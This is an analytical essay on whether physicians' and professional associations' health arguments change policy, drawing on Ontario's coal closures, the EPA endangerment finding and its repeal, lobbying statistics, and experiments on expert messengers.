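Physicians who want a coal-fired power plant closed can argue that its smoke can trigger asthma and heart attacks in people downwind, or that its carbon dioxide harms health by warming the planet. In Ontario they mainly cited smog, and the province closed all its coal plants. Medical organizations that cited global warming have won many declarations but very few binding rules, although they also asked for more and faced stronger opponents.

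### The doctors' numbers in Ontario

In 2003 coal supplied about a quarter of Ontario's electricity, from five plants that the province owned. Environmental and health groups had formed the Ontario Clean Air Alliance in 1997 to get the plants closed. According to *The End of Coal* (Harris, Beck and Gerasimchuk 2015), the alliance's organizers decided that people worried more about their health than about the environment, and that they needed doctors because environmentalists could not speak credibly about health.

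The Ontario Medical Association (OMA), the province's professional association for physicians, did not join the alliance, but in 1998 and 2000 it published studies of air pollution. In the second study, it estimated that ozone and fine particles would cause 1,900 premature deaths, 9,800 hospital admissions and 13,000 emergency visits in 2000, at a cost of about C$10 billion.

Models of this kind start with the pollution people breathe, use epidemiological findings to estimate the extra deaths and illnesses it causes, and assign a dollar value to each case. In a hypothetical city with 10,000 deaths a year, where pollution raises the death rate by 2%, the model would attribute about 200 deaths to pollution. If analysts value each death at $4 million, the estimated cost is $800 million, though hospitals may have spent only a small fraction of that.

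In 2005, consultants for the province estimated the harm from coal plants alone. Toronto's public health department estimated deaths from all air pollution in the city, and the Canadian Environmental Law Association cites those figures to defend closing the plants.

| Estimate | What it covers | Premature deaths a year | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMA, for 2000 | All ozone and fine particles in Ontario | 1,900 | C$10 billion |
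| Province's consultants, 2005 | Ontario's coal plants | About 660 avoidable by closing them | C$3 billion, against C$0.3–1.0 billion for the alternatives |
| Toronto Public Health, for 2000 | All air pollution in Toronto | 1,700 | Not given |

Toronto had only about a fifth of Ontario's people, so it could hardly have suffered 1,700 of the province's 1,900 deaths. The two bodies must have counted differently. Such gaps often arise because some analysts count only deaths within days of a smoggy spell, while others include deaths from years of exposure.

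The OMA's totals also included the effects of pollution from cars, factories and American power plants upwind. Ontario's coal plants emitted about 23% of the province's sulphur dioxide and 14% of its nitrogen oxides in 2001. The alliance based much of its campaign against coal on the OMA's findings, and a hurried reader could easily have blamed coal for all 1,900 deaths.

The OMA itself did not recommend an energy policy. Ted Boadway, who led its work on pollution, said that "the minute doctors start talking about how to generate electricity there's a problem". The alliance asked for the closures instead. The Royal College of Physicians and ASH had divided their work on tobacco in much the same way.

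### Why the plants closed

Ontario's Progressive Conservative government took the first step in 2001, when it ordered the Lakeview plant, near Toronto, to stop burning coal by April 2005. Elizabeth Witmer, the environment minister and a former health minister, had seen evidence linking pollution to emergency admissions, and she gradually persuaded the cabinet to support a wider plan. In the 2003 election all three main parties promised to end coal power, the Conservatives by 2014 and the Liberals and New Democrats by 2007.

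The Liberals won but could not replace the coal-fired electricity in time. They postponed the closures to 2009 and then, in a 2007 regulation, to the end of 2014, which matched their opponents' promise. The last plant, at Thunder Bay, stopped burning coal in April 2014. A 2015 law, listed in the Government of Ontario's *The End of Coal*, prohibits any return to coal power.

Jack Gibbons, who directed the Ontario Clean Air Alliance's campaign, said the Ontario Medical Association's involvement "changed everything" because politicians could ignore environmentalists but not doctors. Harris and colleagues interviewed ten people, several of whom had campaigned for the closures, and they describe this evidence as anecdotal. More useful evidence comes from polls in 1999 and 2001, in which most respondents in southern Ontario wanted the coal plants closed or converted and were willing to pay more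 for electricity. That gave every party a reason to promise to close the plants, although the polls cannot show how many people had changed their minds because of the doctors.

The rival explanations are strong too:

- Ontario mined no coal, so closing the plants threatened few jobs outside the plants themselves.
- The province owned the plants, most of which were ageing, and could write off its own property without compensating anyone.
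- In 2000 contaminated drinking water killed seven people in the town of Walkerton. Many voters partly blamed the Conservatives, who had cut environmental budgets.
- Canada had agreed with the United States to reduce smog, and in 2003 New York's attorney general filed a complaint about pollution from Ontario's plants.

Cheap natural gas helped the government finish phasing out coal, but it cannot explain why the phase-out began. Gas cost considerably more than coal when the parties made their promises, and became cheap only later.

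Large industrial users of electricity opposed closing Ontario's coal plants because they feared higher prices, but they found few allies. The doctors probably made the closures popular, and the closures were easy to carry out because the plants were publicly owned and the province had no coal mines. Without those advantages, the same medical evidence might have led only to filters on the smokestacks. Ontario's power company said filters could have reduced the smog for less money.

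### What happened to the air

Ontario had 53 smog days in 2005 and none in 2014, according to the magazine Policy Options, which adds that closing the coal plants was not the only cause. Cars and American power plants were also becoming cleaner over the same period.

*Did the Coal Phase-out Reduce Ontario Air Pollution?*, published by the Fraser Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that power plants produced little of the province's fine particles and ozone, and that the 2005 estimate of $3 billion in savings came from assuming very large health effects from very small changes in the air. This criticism has some force, but the think tank is wrong to call the 2005 study the rationale for the closures, since the parties had promised them two years earlier. The think tank also describes the $3 billion as savings to the health care system. The Canadian Environmental Law Association replies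 that most people would also count the lives lost, as the study did.

Toronto Public Health found that deaths from air pollution in the city fell by 23% between 2000 and 2011, and credited several policies, including the coal plant closures. Nobody has convincingly isolated how much the closures contributed.

The effect on the climate is much clearer. Ontario's greenhouse gas emissions fell by about 34 million tonnes, or 17%, after 2007, largely because of the coal closures. Its electricity authority called the closures the largest single reduction measure in North America. Physicians had focused mostly on lung health, but they contributed to a larger cut in emissions than most climate campaigns have achieved.

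### Alberta and the national phase-out

Alberta is a harder test, because it mined its own coal, burned it for about half of its electricity, and had private power companies. In October 2015 John Wellner, who had overseen the OMA's cost studies, presented the province's climate panel with the health case for closing the plants. His *Climate, Health, and Alberta's Coal-Fired Power Plants* (2015) was one of several such appeals, and Alberta physicians had made similar arguments for years. In November a newly elected New Democratic government announced that it would end pollution from coal-fired power plants by 2030.

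The timing fits the physicians' account, but the new government wanted a climate plan anyway, and federal rules from 2012 would already have closed most of the plants by 2030. The province promised three companies about C$1.36 billion for having to stop burning coal at their plants early. Carbon prices and cheap gas then pushed coal out sooner than the law required, and Alberta's last coal unit switched to gas in 2024. The health argument helped justify the policy, but the payments did more to weaken the opposition.

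Physicians then called for a national end to coal power. In 2016 the Canadian Association of Physicians for the Environment, a campaign group, led 15 health organizations in asking for this by 2025, as the Canadian Medical Association's journal, CMAJ, reported. In a separate report, announced in the David Suzuki Foundation's *New report from doctors, health and environment groups call on federal government*, doctors and environmental groups asked for 2030. The federal government chose 2030 that November and wrote it into regulations in 2018. By then Alberta, which burned more coal for power than any other province, had accepted that date.

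### Appeals about the whole planet

In September 2021 more than 200 medical journals published the same editorial, asking governments for emergency action to limit warming and restore nature. But it called for changes to transport, cities, food, finance and health care, so no single official could have adopted it as written.

A second joint editorial, in October 2023, was more specific, asking WHO to declare the climate and nature crisis a global health emergency by its assembly in May 2024. WHO did not, though the assembly passed a resolution on climate and health. A declaration would have had little legal force anyway, because WHO can only make recommendations to governments during such an emergency.

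National associations have also made declarations, and in 2022 the AMA called climate change a public health crisis. It has worked through the Medical Society Consortium on Climate and Health too, which several American medical societies founded in 2017 to inform the public and policymakers. These efforts have spread the idea that climate change is a medical problem, but they have not clearly led to any federal law.

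Health organizations have also become more visible at the annual UN climate meetings. The 2023 meeting in Dubai held the first official day on health, and more than 120 governments endorsed a voluntary health declaration that did not mention fossil fuels. The nearest thing to a binding text is the 2015 Paris Agreement, which refers to the right to health only in its preamble. That reference does not require any country to cut its emissions.

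This record does not prove that arguments based on global warming fail. The Ontario campaign sought to close five plants owned by one government, while the editorials called for nearly every government to transform its economy. A fairer comparison would need two campaigns for the same measure, one about local illness and one about global warming, but such pairs are rare. Experiments can at least vary the argument while keeping the policy the same.

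### The endangerment finding

An argument about global warming and health did have legal force in one American case. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate pollution from new vehicles if it decides the pollution endangers public health or welfare. In 2007 the Supreme Court rejected the EPA's refusal to make that decision for greenhouse gases, because the agency's reasons were not scientific. In December 2009 the EPA found that six greenhouse gases endangered health and welfare. It expected warming to bring more dangerous heat, worse ozone smog and more extreme weather.

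After the 2009 finding, the EPA limited emissions from cars, and similar findings supported rules for power plants and for oil and gas facilities. Medical research contributed to the 2009 finding, but medical associations deserve only modest credit. States and environmental groups had brought the Supreme Court case, and the EPA relied mainly on large scientific assessments. Under the Act, the EPA could also have based the finding on harm to welfare alone, which includes harm to crops and property.

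The Trump administration proposed to repeal the finding in the summer of 2025. According to a timeline by the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, the EPA argued that it lacked authority over gases without direct local or regional effects, that American vehicles emitted too little to matter, and that regulating their emissions would be futile. It also called the science too uncertain, citing a report by five outside scientists recruited by the Department of Energy.

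Medical bodies objected almost unanimously. The American Lung Association (2025) sent a letter from 78 health organizations, followed by detailed comments from 16. More than 120 organizations signed another letter, which the Medical Society Consortium on Climate and Health announced in *Leading Health and Medical Organizations Urge EPA to Uphold Greenhouse Gas Endangerment* (2025). Common Dreams reported that the signatories included the AMA and the American College of Physicians.

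The EPA repealed the finding anyway in February 2026, along with all federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. By then it had dropped its argument that the science was uncertain (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, *Eliminating the Foundation*, 2026). The medical comments may have contributed to that change, but there are at least two other explanations. A federal court had ruled that the Department of Energy's group broke the law on open meetings and balanced advice. The agency also had a strategic reason to rely on legal arguments, because if the courts agree that the Act does not cover greenhouse gases, future administrations could not use it to regulate them.

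The EPA's main legal argument was that "air pollution" in this part of the Act means pollution that causes harm through local or regional exposure, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis's *EPA Rescinds 2009 Endangerment Finding, Eliminates Federal Vehicle Greenhouse Gas Standards* (2026). If that reading is right, physicians could prove that warming kills people and still not show that the EPA may regulate its causes. Their unity and expertise did not help much because the agency was no longer deciding a medical question.

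### The lawsuits

When officials will not listen to associations, the associations can challenge them in court. On February 18, 2026, the American Public Health Association, the American Lung Association and other health and environmental groups filed the first lawsuit against the repeal. Two dozen states followed in March. By August the parties were still arguing over whether to pause the case while the EPA considered requests to reopen its decision (*American Public Health Association v. EPA*, Climate Litigation Database docket, 2026). The litigation was still pending on November 19 (Jones, *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests*, 2026), so the repeal remained in place with no ruling on whether it was legal.

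In September the EPA also repealed the 2024 carbon standards for power plants and proposed to find that emissions from those plants do not endanger health, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Trump EPA Proposes Repeal of Power Plant Endangerment Finding* (2026). Three days later the American Lung Association and its allies sued again. Jones (2026) reports in *EPA Power Repeal Faces Health Group Lawsuit* that the groups accuse the agency of removing required limits without replacing them.

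Health groups can also make a local argument against these repeals, because cars and power plants that emit more carbon dioxide usually emit more ordinary pollution too. *Losing the Endangerment Finding* (2026), a Resources for the Future analysis, estimates that the finished and proposed rollbacks, including weaker limits on ordinary vehicle pollution, would cause 95,000 premature deaths from fine particles and ozone between 2032 and 2050, or about 5,000 a year. This excludes any deaths from warming. For the power plant repeal, the lost health benefits alone are worth more than double the savings the EPA expects.

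Law360's *DC Circ. Preserves Biden-Era EPA Soot Rule* reports that the federal appeals court hearing these cases kept a tighter national limit on soot, although the administration had asked it to strike the limit down. Soot harms the people who breathe it, so nobody could use the local-exposure argument against that rule. But a different part of the Act governs soot, and one ruling is weak evidence that courts generally favor rules that address local harms.

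Canadian health and climate organizations are trying to get local benefits counted before a rule is final. In a July 2026 letter, The Atmospheric Fund's *Measuring the Economic Health Benefits of Tailpipe Emission Standards*, they asked the environment minister to include the dollar value of avoided illness in the official analysis of new vehicle standards. Officials could easily adopt this request as written, and doing so would make it harder for opponents to claim that the standards have costs but no benefits.

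### Hospitals' own emissions

Health care produces roughly 4% to 5% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, and a larger share of America's. Critics can reasonably ask why physicians criticize power companies while their own hospitals burn gas and throw away large amounts of plastic. Physicians who accept the criticism reply that cutting health care's emissions would show that they mean what they say.

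There is little sign that accusing physicians of hypocrisy over hospitals' own emissions has decided any policy. Ontario's politicians trusted doctors about smog without asking how hospitals heated their buildings, and the EPA did not need to accuse doctors of hypocrisy to repeal its finding. Hospitals must also keep treating patients while they cut emissions, so a large footprint is not good evidence of insincerity. Still, if physicians ignored that footprint, opponents could easily use it against them.

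Physicians have good reason to start with their own sector because they control much of what happens there. In 2020, England's NHS set a target of net-zero direct emissions by 2040, and a 2022 law requires its organizations to take national climate targets into account. Anaesthetists campaigned against desflurane, an anaesthetic gas that warms the planet about 2,500 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. They already had good substitutes, and many hospitals stopped buying it before any law required them to. Since January 2026, the European Union has banned its use except where a patient medically needs it. Physicians can claim some credit for this binding climate rule, though desflurane accounts for only a tiny part of global emissions.

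## Statistical studies of lobbying across many issues

Historians prefer famous campaigns, such as those over boilers, atomic energy, cigarettes and coal, so their books are a poor guide to how often campaigns succeed. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 1,000 campaigns succeed, and that historians write about half of the successes but only one in twenty of the failures. Their books would describe 50 successes and 45 failures. A reader might conclude that campaigns succeed about half the time, when the true rate is one in ten.

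Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing issues without regard to how they ended. Studies that do this find that most attempts to change policy fail.

### Ninety-eight issues chosen at random

For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2008), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues randomly selected organizations from the reports that groups must file when they lobby the US federal government, giving the most active ones a higher chance of selection. They asked a lobbyist at each organization to name the last issue he or she had worked on, which produced 98 issues from 1999 to 2002. These ranged from famous ones, such as trade with China, to obscure ones, such as the fees that clinical social workers receive for treating patients in nursing facilities.

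The researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials. On each issue, they grouped the people and organizations that wanted the same outcome into a "side", and they followed the issues for four years.

| Result | Issues after two years | Issues after four years |
|---|---|---|
| No change in policy | 68 | 58 |
| Modest change | 13 | 13 |
| Significant change | 17 | 27 |

An organization that opposed every change would have won on more than half of these issues even if it had done nothing. Officials have time for only a few of the proposals they receive, and a proposal can fail at many points. On 22 of the issues, supporters of change also split into rival sides that wanted different changes, while defenders of existing policy almost always formed a single side.

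A proposal can fail even when nobody organizes against it. *Does Money Buy Power?* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007), an earlier paper from the same project, describes a campaign by telephone companies to abolish a 3% tax on phone bills that dated from the Spanish-American War. Nearly 100 business and consumer groups supported repeal, and only two House members voted against it in May 2000. But Senate leaders had other priorities, and when the measure was finally attached to a spending bill, the president vetoed the bill for unrelated reasons. By the next Congress the budget surplus was gone, and the campaign no longer had a chance of succeeding.

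Significant policy changes were about twice as common as modest ones, which helps explain why organizations keep lobbying even when change is unlikely. On 62 of the 98 issues, lobbying began before the two-year Congress in which the researchers first studied the issue and continued after it ended.

Existing policy partly reflects earlier lobbying, so its advantage does not mean that lobbyists are powerless. Banks that defend a profitable student loan programme, for example, may be protecting something they won years ago.

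### Money, allies and the White House

The side that spent more on lobbying got what it wanted on 52% of the issues where the researchers could compare spending, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions did so on 47%. Wealthy organizations often faced wealthy opponents, and many had poorer allies who won or lost with them.

Only 19 of the 98 issues had one side that was much richer than its opponents. When the richer side defended existing policy, it prevented change on six of seven issues. When the richer side wanted change, policy changed on five of twelve issues (42%). Baumgartner and colleagues treat both results as signs that wealth helps, but 42% is almost exactly the rate of policy change across all 98 issues.

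Their statistical model, which gives better evidence, compares sides that wanted change and had a large advantage in resources with similar sides at a disadvantage. The better-off sides had a 32% chance of at least some change within two years, compared with 17% for the others. After four years, the model showed no clear advantage for the better-off sides.

The president's position mattered far more than money. When the administration actively sought change, significant change followed within four years on eight of 12 issues. When it defended existing policy, significant change followed on only three of 18. Some of this difference may arise because presidents avoid fights they expect to lose, but it fits the history of missile defence and of the EPA's endangerment finding, where a new president could undo what scientists or physicians had helped to win.

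### Professional associations in the sample

Professional associations made up 11% of the organizations that played a major part in the 98 issues, according to Leech and colleagues. On average, the associations spent about $980,000 on lobbying in six months, while citizen groups spent about $178,000.

They also had the most allies among committee leaders in Congress and senior officials in government departments.

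| Type of organization | Average number of these allies |
|---|---|
| Professional associations | 3.7 |
| Trade associations | 2.9 |
| Business corporations | 2.7 |
| Citizen groups | 2.3 |
| Unions | 2.3 |

This is encouraging for professional associations, because allies at this level were the only resource correlated with success on most of the researchers' measures. But the correlation was below 0.2, so the number of allies accounted for only about 3% of the variation in results. An association also shared its allies with everyone else on its side, and it may have had many allies simply because it worked on subjects that interest many officials, such as health care.

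Baumgartner and colleagues measured success by side and by resources, so they did not calculate a separate success rate for professional associations. Their closest comparison covers 16 issues on which business groups alone faced citizen groups allied with either unions or professional associations. Business won nine and the coalitions won seven. That is a respectable record for the coalitions, but the comparison does not show how much professional associations contributed to it.

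In the debate over prescription drug coverage for older Americans, the AMA supported President Bush's plan, which became law. Drug companies, insurers and pharmacy chains supported it too, so it is difficult to tell how much the AMA influenced the outcome. Counting victories would give the AMA as much credit as the drug companies or the president.

### Whom historians credit

Historians give interest groups a larger role. *Interest group influence on US policy change* (Grossmann, 2012) pooled 268 books and articles, each covering at least ten years of American domestic policy. It recorded how these historians explained 790 significant laws, executive orders, agency rules and court decisions between 1945 and 2004. They gave interest groups some of the credit for 385 of them (49%). The share was highest for laws passed by Congress (55%) and lowest for court decisions (37%).

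Historians credited advocacy groups with policy changes more often than business, unions or professional associations, although advocacy groups are fewer and poorer than business groups. According to Grossmann in Sunlight Foundation's *Who has a say in Washington*, the organizations credited most often were the AFL-CIO, a federation of unions; the NAACP and the ACLU, which campaign for civil rights and civil liberties; and the US Conference of Mayors. The historians named nearly 300 organizations, but fewer than 10% had a part in three or more changes, according to Sunlight Foundation's *What it takes to be a major player in policymaking*.

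The histories include hardly any failed proposals, as Grossmann acknowledges, so the 49% is not a success rate. Interest groups may have worked just as hard for thousands of measures that never passed. Groups that specialize in blocking measures would also get little credit.

Historians cited research findings more often than public opinion as a reason for change. But Grossmann cautions scholars not to make too much of this, because most of these findings reached policymakers through summaries by government agencies and interest groups. This supports the idea that access matters, since good research seems to need an organization that officials already listen to.

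### Proposals with and without organized support

The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 proposed policy changes, including ones that failed. National surveys had asked Americans about these proposals between 1981 and 2002. Gilens and Page checked whether the government adopted each one within four years, and recorded which of Washington's most powerful interest groups and industries supported or opposed it.

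They summarized this support as ln(F + 1) − ln(O + 1), where F is the number of groups in favor and O the number opposed. A group with a mild preference counted as half a group. Because of the logarithms, each extra group on a side changes the score less than the one before. If no group is opposed, the first supporter raises the score by 0.69 and the eleventh by 0.09.

Gilens and Page estimated that, with public opinion held constant, a proposal had a 16% chance of adoption when five groups strongly opposed it and none supported it, and a 47% chance when groups were strongly in favor. Business and professional groups together had nearly twice the estimated effect of mass-membership groups, mainly because about twice as many of them took part in each issue. Gilens and Page did not estimate a separate effect for professional associations.

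In the Sunlight Foundation article, Grossmann mainly criticizes the study's selection of groups. Its list had only five public interest groups, most of them conservative, and no environmental, consumer or civil rights groups. It included two of the 28 advocacy groups that historians credit most. The study is therefore weak evidence that advocacy groups matter less than business.

Grossmann also points out that the listed groups succeeded on average 74% of the time when they opposed a proposal, but barely more than half the time when they supported one. This comparison is misleading without a baseline. In Gilens and Page's model, a proposal had roughly a 30% chance of adoption when organized support was evenly balanced. A group that opposed proposals but did nothing could therefore expect about 70% of them to fail, which is only slightly below 74%. The groups' record when they supported change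 looks more impressive, because just over 50% is well above 30%. But they may have chosen to support proposals that were already likely to pass.

### Backing likely winners

An association with no influence can look powerful if it backs bills that were already likely to pass. In an example with invented numbers, a legislature considers 200 bills. Party leaders support 40 of them, and 70% of those pass. Only 10% of the other 160 pass. An association endorses 30 of the bills that leaders support and none of the others, and its endorsements have no effect.

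| Bills | Passed, with endorsement | Passed, without endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders support the bill | 21 of 30 (70%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Leaders do not support the bill | None endorsed | 16 of 160 (10%) |
| All bills | 21 of 30 (70%) | 23 of 170 (14%) |

Among bills that leaders support, the association's endorsement makes no difference to whether a bill passes, even though endorsed bills overall pass five times as often as others. The association could still truthfully report that 70% of the bills it endorsed became law.

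A study can also make the opposite mistake and miss real influence. Suppose the association instead endorses 40 of the bills that leaders do not support, and doubles their chance of passing from 10% to 20%. Eight of the 40 pass, compared with 40 of the 160 bills it does not endorse, or 25%. Because the endorsed bills pass less often, the association appears to hurt their chances even though it improved them.

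Leech and colleagues note that organizations decide how much to commit to an issue based on the likelihood of success and what their rivals are doing. Strolovich and Grossmann give the related example of a pledge against tax increases that many first-year members of Congress signed. Most of the signers already opposed tax increases, so their later votes show little about the pledge's effect.

Researchers can reduce this bias by comparing proposals that had similar chances before the association took a position. For example, they can compare bills that had already passed committee, as the 1977 recombinant DNA bill had. But they rarely know everything that lobbyists knew about a bill's chances. In field experiments, researchers avoid the problem by choosing at random which legislators to lobby.

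### Diverse coalitions

Many organizations look for allies unlike themselves. The telephone companies recruited consumer groups because, as one member of their coalition said, they had to "put a human face on this". In another campaign, drug companies and AIDS activists, who usually fought over drug prices, jointly asked Congress to pay for medicines for people without adequate insurance. Each company contributed $5,000 and each activist group $500. This coalition got more funding, but the telephone companies failed, so a diverse coalition does not guarantee success.

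In a 2019 study of lobbying coalitions in several European countries, the political scientist Wiebke Junk found that diverse coalitions had an advantage on issues that attracted a lot of attention, but not on obscure ones. A plausible reason is that officials want evidence of broad support when many people are watching, while a few organizations with the same expertise can more easily agree on a precise request on technical questions.

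Agencies may respond differently to lobbying than legislatures do. A review by the Cato Institute notes that Baumgartner's sample centres on Congress, and that powerful groups may face less opposition inside agencies. Nelson and Yackee (2012) studied coalitions that lobbied US agencies over proposed rules. They found that agencies were more likely to change a rule when a coalition's members agreed on what they wanted and when the coalition was larger. This supports unity as a condition for success, though a coalition may also grow because its request is already popular.

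Two of the 98 issues suggest that broad agreement can help change policy. A law to protect hospital workers from needle injuries passed both houses of Congress without an opposing vote. The EPA ordered a 90% cut in the sulphur content of gasoline after a report showed that this would reduce harmful emissions much more than redesigning engines would. Oil refiners objected, but the scientific consensus was strong and car makers had joined environmentalists in supporting the cut. The science and the alliance probably reinforced each other, because the report gave car makers a good reason to want cleaner fuel instead of new engines.

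Such alliances may be getting harder to build in the United States. The political scientist Jesse Crosson finds that interest groups increasingly take positions outside their expertise to support one party's coalition (discussed in Grossmann 2025, *Counterproductive interest group polarization*). Historically, coalitions that crossed party lines have been more effective. A professional association that joins a party's coalition may gain access while that party governs, but it risks losing allies whose votes it needs to pass a law.

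## Experiments and surveys on whether expert messengers persuade

Experimenters have tested messages from voters, lobbyists, doctors and scientists by choosing at random who receives them, but apparently nobody has run such an experiment on a professional association's campaign for a major law.

### Emails and briefings for legislators

A New Hampshire coalition for smoke-free workplaces let the communication researcher Daniel Bergan randomly choose which legislators its supporters would email. Bergan (2023), in *Ask the expert*, estimates that the emails raised support on critical votes by 20 percentage points. Porter Magee (2020), in *Experiments in Advocacy*, gives the sample as 120 legislators. If half were in each group, a simple comparison would have a margin of error of about 18 points, so the true effect could be much smaller than 20 points.

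The legislators received only about three emails each, according to *Writing Your Representatives*, a post on an online forum. But each represented only about 3,000 people. Members of the US Congress typically received 1,000 to 1,500 messages a week in 2013, so they would hardly have noticed three more.

Bergan and Richard Cole ran a similar experiment on 148 Michigan legislators, some of whom received 22, 33 or 65 phone calls from constituents about an anti-bullying bill. Bergan (2015), in *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*, puts the increase in support at 11 to 12 points. More calls did not make the effect larger. In both states the messages came from voters, who needed no expertise. An association with members in many districts could use the same method, but its members would be persuading legislators partly as constituents.

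Expert information was less persuasive when lobbyists supplied it. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer 2023) describes four experiments in two state legislatures. In a Southern state, a disabled veteran and campaigner for veterans briefed randomly chosen legislators in person about bills to help veterans. A staffer for the legislature's Veterans' Caucus gave other legislators the same information. The researchers counted how often legislators cosponsored the bills.

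The veteran's briefings had no detectable effect. Legislators cosponsored 26.7% of the bills the staffer briefed them on, compared with 16.3% in the control group, but the staffer happened to get more of the popular bills. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimated an effect of 4 percentage points with a standard error of 3.1, which is compatible with no effect. They still conclude that the staffer was influential. An earlier experiment in the same legislature gives that conclusion some support, since a staffer's briefings raised cosponsorship by about 5 percentage points.

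The other three experiments took place in a Northern state, where lobbyists for colleges emailed research on education funding to about 200 legislators at a time. The researchers measured whether legislators tweeted their support, and hardly any did, with or without the research. In two of these experiments, the control group also received the request to tweet, so those two tested only whether adding the research helped. The proposals were already mostly written, and Camp and colleagues suggest that lobbyists may have more influence while legislators are still drafting a bill.

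Other experiments on lobbyists have had mixed results. Camp and colleagues cite one in which a phone call from an interest group's employee did not make legislators more likely to support the group's bill. In another, lobbyists increased legislators' public support for a budget item by 12 points, but only when they took the legislators' staff to dinner instead of meeting them at the capitol.

Lobbyists also need to get a meeting first. In Kalla and Broockman's *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), a political organization emailed 191 congressional offices asking them to meet some of its members, described either as local constituents or as local campaign donors. Senior policymakers made themselves available three to four times as often when they expected donors. Money was only weakly related to winning in the studies of Congress, but it evidently helps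 people get access.

### Showing research to mayors

The best experimental evidence that research can change a policy comes from Brazil. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) worked with a national confederation of municipalities at a convention for 1,818 mayors. They invited 881 of the mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session about sending taxpayers reminder letters. The presenter explained what earlier trials had found and showed a sample letter.

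Fifteen to 24 months later, 32% of municipalities in the control group were using reminders. Attending the session raised that share by 10 percentage points. Only 38% of the invited mayors attended, so the average effect across all those invited was about 4 points.

In a separate experiment, the researchers gave 764 officials lottery tickets for a trip to the United States and let them trade some for the results of a study on early childhood programmes. On average, the officials gave up tickets worth about $36. About three-quarters changed their beliefs after seeing the results.

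| Messenger | Decision-makers | Outcome | Effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constituents, by email | 120 New Hampshire legislators | Votes for smoke-free workplaces | +20 |
| Constituents, by phone | 148 Michigan legislators | Support for an anti-bullying bill | +11 to +12 |
| Veteran, in person | 81 Southern legislators, including the control group | Cosponsoring veterans' bills | −1.2 |
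| Legislative staffer, in person | The same 81 | Cosponsoring veterans' bills | +4.0 |
| College lobbyist, 2016 | 210 Northern legislators | Supportive tweets | −1.4 |
| College lobbyist, 2017 | 206 Northern legislators | Supportive tweets | −0.9 |
| President of a college trade association, 2018 | 196 Northern legislators | Supportive tweets | 0.0 |
| Presenter at a research session | 1,818 Brazilian mayors | Use of tax reminders | +10 for those who attended |

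None of the five effects that Camp and colleagues estimated in the two legislatures they studied is statistically distinguishable from zero. The Brazilian mayors probably responded more because reminder letters were cheap and uncontroversial, brought in money, and didn't need a legislature's vote. This supports the view that professional associations are more likely to change policy when they propose a specific remedy and opposition is weak. British ministers in 1962 also had good evidence and specific proposals on smoking, but acting on them seemed to threaten tax revenue and votes.

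### Telling the public what doctors think

The experiment closest to the work of a professional association took place in the Czech Republic, where every doctor must belong to the Czech Medical Chamber. Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues (2022), in *Communicating doctors' consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations*, polled doctors through the Chamber in February 2021. Of the 9,650 who answered, 89% trusted the approved vaccines, while the public's most common guess of that share was 50%.

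In March the researchers showed the poll's results to a randomly chosen half of 2,101 adults. From July to November, when any adult could get a vaccine, the vaccination rate was 3.5 to 4.4 percentage points higher in this group than in the control group. Since 70% to 75% of the control group were vaccinated, the information reduced the number of unvaccinated people by about 13% to 16%. It also cost very little. The researchers checked many participants' reports against vaccination certificates and a second survey, and found no sign that people who had seen the results were more likely to lie.

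Only 24% of the doctors contacted had answered the poll, but they resembled Czech doctors overall in age, sex and location. The experiment does not show that doctors persuade better than anyone else, because the control group received no poll of another group, such as nurses or teachers.

The Polish researchers Czarnek and Kossowska (2024), in *Strong correlational but no causal evidence*, ran one survey and two experiments with 2,362 people in all. Telling participants that scientists agreed the vaccines were safe made them think more scientists agreed, but did not significantly change their attitudes to vaccination or their plans to get vaccinated. An earlier American experiment, *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines* (2015), did find an effect on attitudes, but its sample was small and unrepresentative.

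Timing may explain the difference. Most of the Czechs could not yet get a vaccine when they learned what doctors thought. The first Polish experiment took place in December 2021, when vaccines had been widely available for months and nearly half the population was still unvaccinated. Many of the remaining sceptics had probably made up their minds. If timing does explain the difference, an association should publicize its members' agreement before people make up their minds. Nobody has tested the timing explanation directly, and differences between the two countries or the two messages could also account for the results.

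### Health messages about climate change

In a 2021 experiment, John Kotcher and colleagues tested how Americans respond to messages that present climate change as a threat to health, randomly varying the information in each message. Messages were more effective when they described the health risks, offered solutions and appealed to social norms. Because the experiment varied what people read, it cannot show how much difference it makes when the speaker is a physician.

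Offering solutions matters because a frightening message can persuade people and still make them less likely to act. Porter Magee describes two experiments that Adam Seth Levine and Reuben Kline ran using an environmental organization's email list of about 101,000 people. In one, some recipients read an extra paragraph saying that climate change threatened their own health. The paragraph moved their opinions toward the organization's position but reduced petition signatures by 13%. Levine and Kline think the threat made people preoccupied with their own needs and less willing to give time to a cause.

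In a later experiment of similar size, information about the current health damage from energy use again reduced signatures, but information about the health benefits of clean energy increased them. Ontario's campaigners against coal could present both kinds of information, since closing the plants promised cleaner air fairly soon. Physicians who warn of nuclear war have a harder time, because preventing a war leaves conditions as they are.

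### What advocacy costs a scientist

Scientists sometimes avoid politics because they fear losing credibility. Kotcher and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* They showed 1,235 Americans a biography of a fictional climate scientist and one of six Facebook posts by him. Some posts gave information, while others called for action. Participants found him about as credible when he asked for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants as when he reported a finding. He lost credibility only when he recommended building more nuclear plants. Trust in climate scientists as a group did not differ significantly across the six posts.

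*Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang 2023) found a much larger loss of trust. The journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in October 2020. In 2021, Zhang told a random half of 4,260 Americans about the endorsement and gave the others neutral information about the journal. Trump supporters who learned of the endorsement trusted *Nature* much less, trusted scientists in general somewhat less, and were much less likely to request the journal's articles on COVID vaccines. Biden supporters' trust hardly rose. The endorsement did not appear to change participants' opinions of the candidates.

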